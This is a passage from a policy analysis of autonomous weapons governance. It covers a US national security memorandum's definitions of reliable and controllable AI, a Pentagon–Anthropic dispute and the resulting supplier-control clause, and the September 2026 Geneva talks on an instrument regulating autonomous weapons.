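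The memorandum gives some idea of what the update should contain. It tells national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining that performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. By these definitions, the gun-truck drone was fairly reliable but not robust.

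Controllability means being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action as needed". A strict reading would exclude a drone that attacks beyond radio contact, because nobody can monitor or correct it. A looser reading would allow it if the army examines the results afterwards and fixes the software before the next mission. The Pentagon will have to choose between these readings or say when each applies. The memorandum does not define predictability or understandability.

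The memorandum orders work that could help a commander who depends on other people's knowledge. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI and to set up a training curriculum covering AI's limitations. Its paragraph on accountability holds commanders responsible for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but does not mention weapons that hit the wrong target, for which commanders answer under other rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command, not with outside regulators.

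A week after Trump signed it, Gallego sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and how the Pentagon would balance speed against the risk that enemies would manipulate its weapons. He asked about safeguards for civilians in host countries and briefings for allies whose territory the weapons enter. He also asked whether adversaries were seeking to use accidents to get US forces expelled, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body working on such weapons, had its own staff for reducing civilian harm.

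Gallego's main fear was that the update would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to use their judgment. Shorter testing would give commanders less evidence for any doubts, and limits on their judgment would leave them less free to act on those doubts.

### When the supplier has doubts

A company that builds the software may also doubt that a weapon is ready. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept its terms for using their models. The next month, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute raised the question of who decides whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets.

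NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations says many people see this clause as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

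The government has a strong case for keeping control. A commander can't plan an attack around a drone that its manufacturer might switch off halfway through, and officers answer to elected leaders in a way that companies don't. But the supplier may know things about the model that nobody in the Pentagon knows, such as what it was trained on and where it failed in private tests. Its refusal could be the first warning that the model is unfit for a particular job. If a company loses its contracts for refusing, other suppliers may not disclose their doubts.

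The government could keep the final decision and still require suppliers to disclose known failures to the testers. Disclosure would help a commander more than a supplier's right to refuse would, because she can't learn from a refusal which conditions to avoid.

### What governments have agreed in Geneva

Treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block what most want. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the group of experts agreed on "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning possible contents for an agreement. The group left the agreement's legal status open.

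Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to treaty negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, a majority. Austria argued that more discussion without negotiation would settle nothing, while Britain wanted a next step that preserved the consensus.

The review conference that ended on 21 November gave the group of experts two more years. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the group's mandate is to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group can recommend that the instrument be binding, but nobody has promised that it will be.

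The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called this a missed opportunity. According to Anews, it wants a binding agreement that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the others. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

### The agreed elements and a cautious commander

A commander who wanted to keep control of her weapons would already ask for most of what the experts agreed on, and for some things they left out.

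| What she would want | What the September elements contain |
|---|---|
| To foretell the weapon's effects where she will use it | A requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, but no mention of predictability or reliability |
| To know why it chooses its targets | No mention of explainability |
| To direct, limit and stop it | A requirement for control and human judgment, to ensure that its use complies with the law |
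| To find out afterwards what went wrong | Measures on responsibility and accountability, but no mention of traceability |

Earlier drafts included the missing words, which Human Rights Watch lists among the late deletions. The loss may matter less for predictability than for the others, because understanding a weapon's anticipated effects requires some ability to predict them. The phrase "in different circumstances", from the chair's account of the elements, would also cover the gun-truck drone's move from desert to town.

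The experts also made one distinction that a careful commander probably would. The chair recorded that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category, such as tanks, and it chooses among them, it can count as autonomous. The Pentagon defines a specific target group the same way.

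But the experts' description depends on what a weapon can do, not on how a unit has set it up. A drone like the Altius could therefore count as autonomous even if an operator approves every attack, although the Pentagon would treat it as semi-autonomous when used that way. A commander would care more about how the drone is set up, as long as she could be sure that nobody would change the setup.

So the elements would require little that a cautious commander does not already do. They would make more difference to a careless commander, or to a careful one under pressure to launch, but only if governments made them binding or copied them into their own orders. A colonel who refuses to send a drone into a town is in a stronger position if she can cite a rule as well as her own doubts.

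The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would be hard to write because the same drone can be predictable in one place and not in another. Banning the gun-truck drone would stop an army from using it in the desert, where it works. A rule against using any weapon where its users cannot predict its effects would work better, though outsiders would find it harder to check. Some designs might still deserve a complete ban, such as a weapon that keeps changing its own targeting rules after launch.

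Military caution gives much less support to the ban on weapons that directly target people. An army could build a drone that reliably found enemy soldiers in a valley with no civilians, attacked nobody else and stopped on command. A commander might trust it completely and have good military reasons to use it. Governments that want to forbid such a weapon will have to argue that machines should not choose which people to kill, even when commanders can control the machines.
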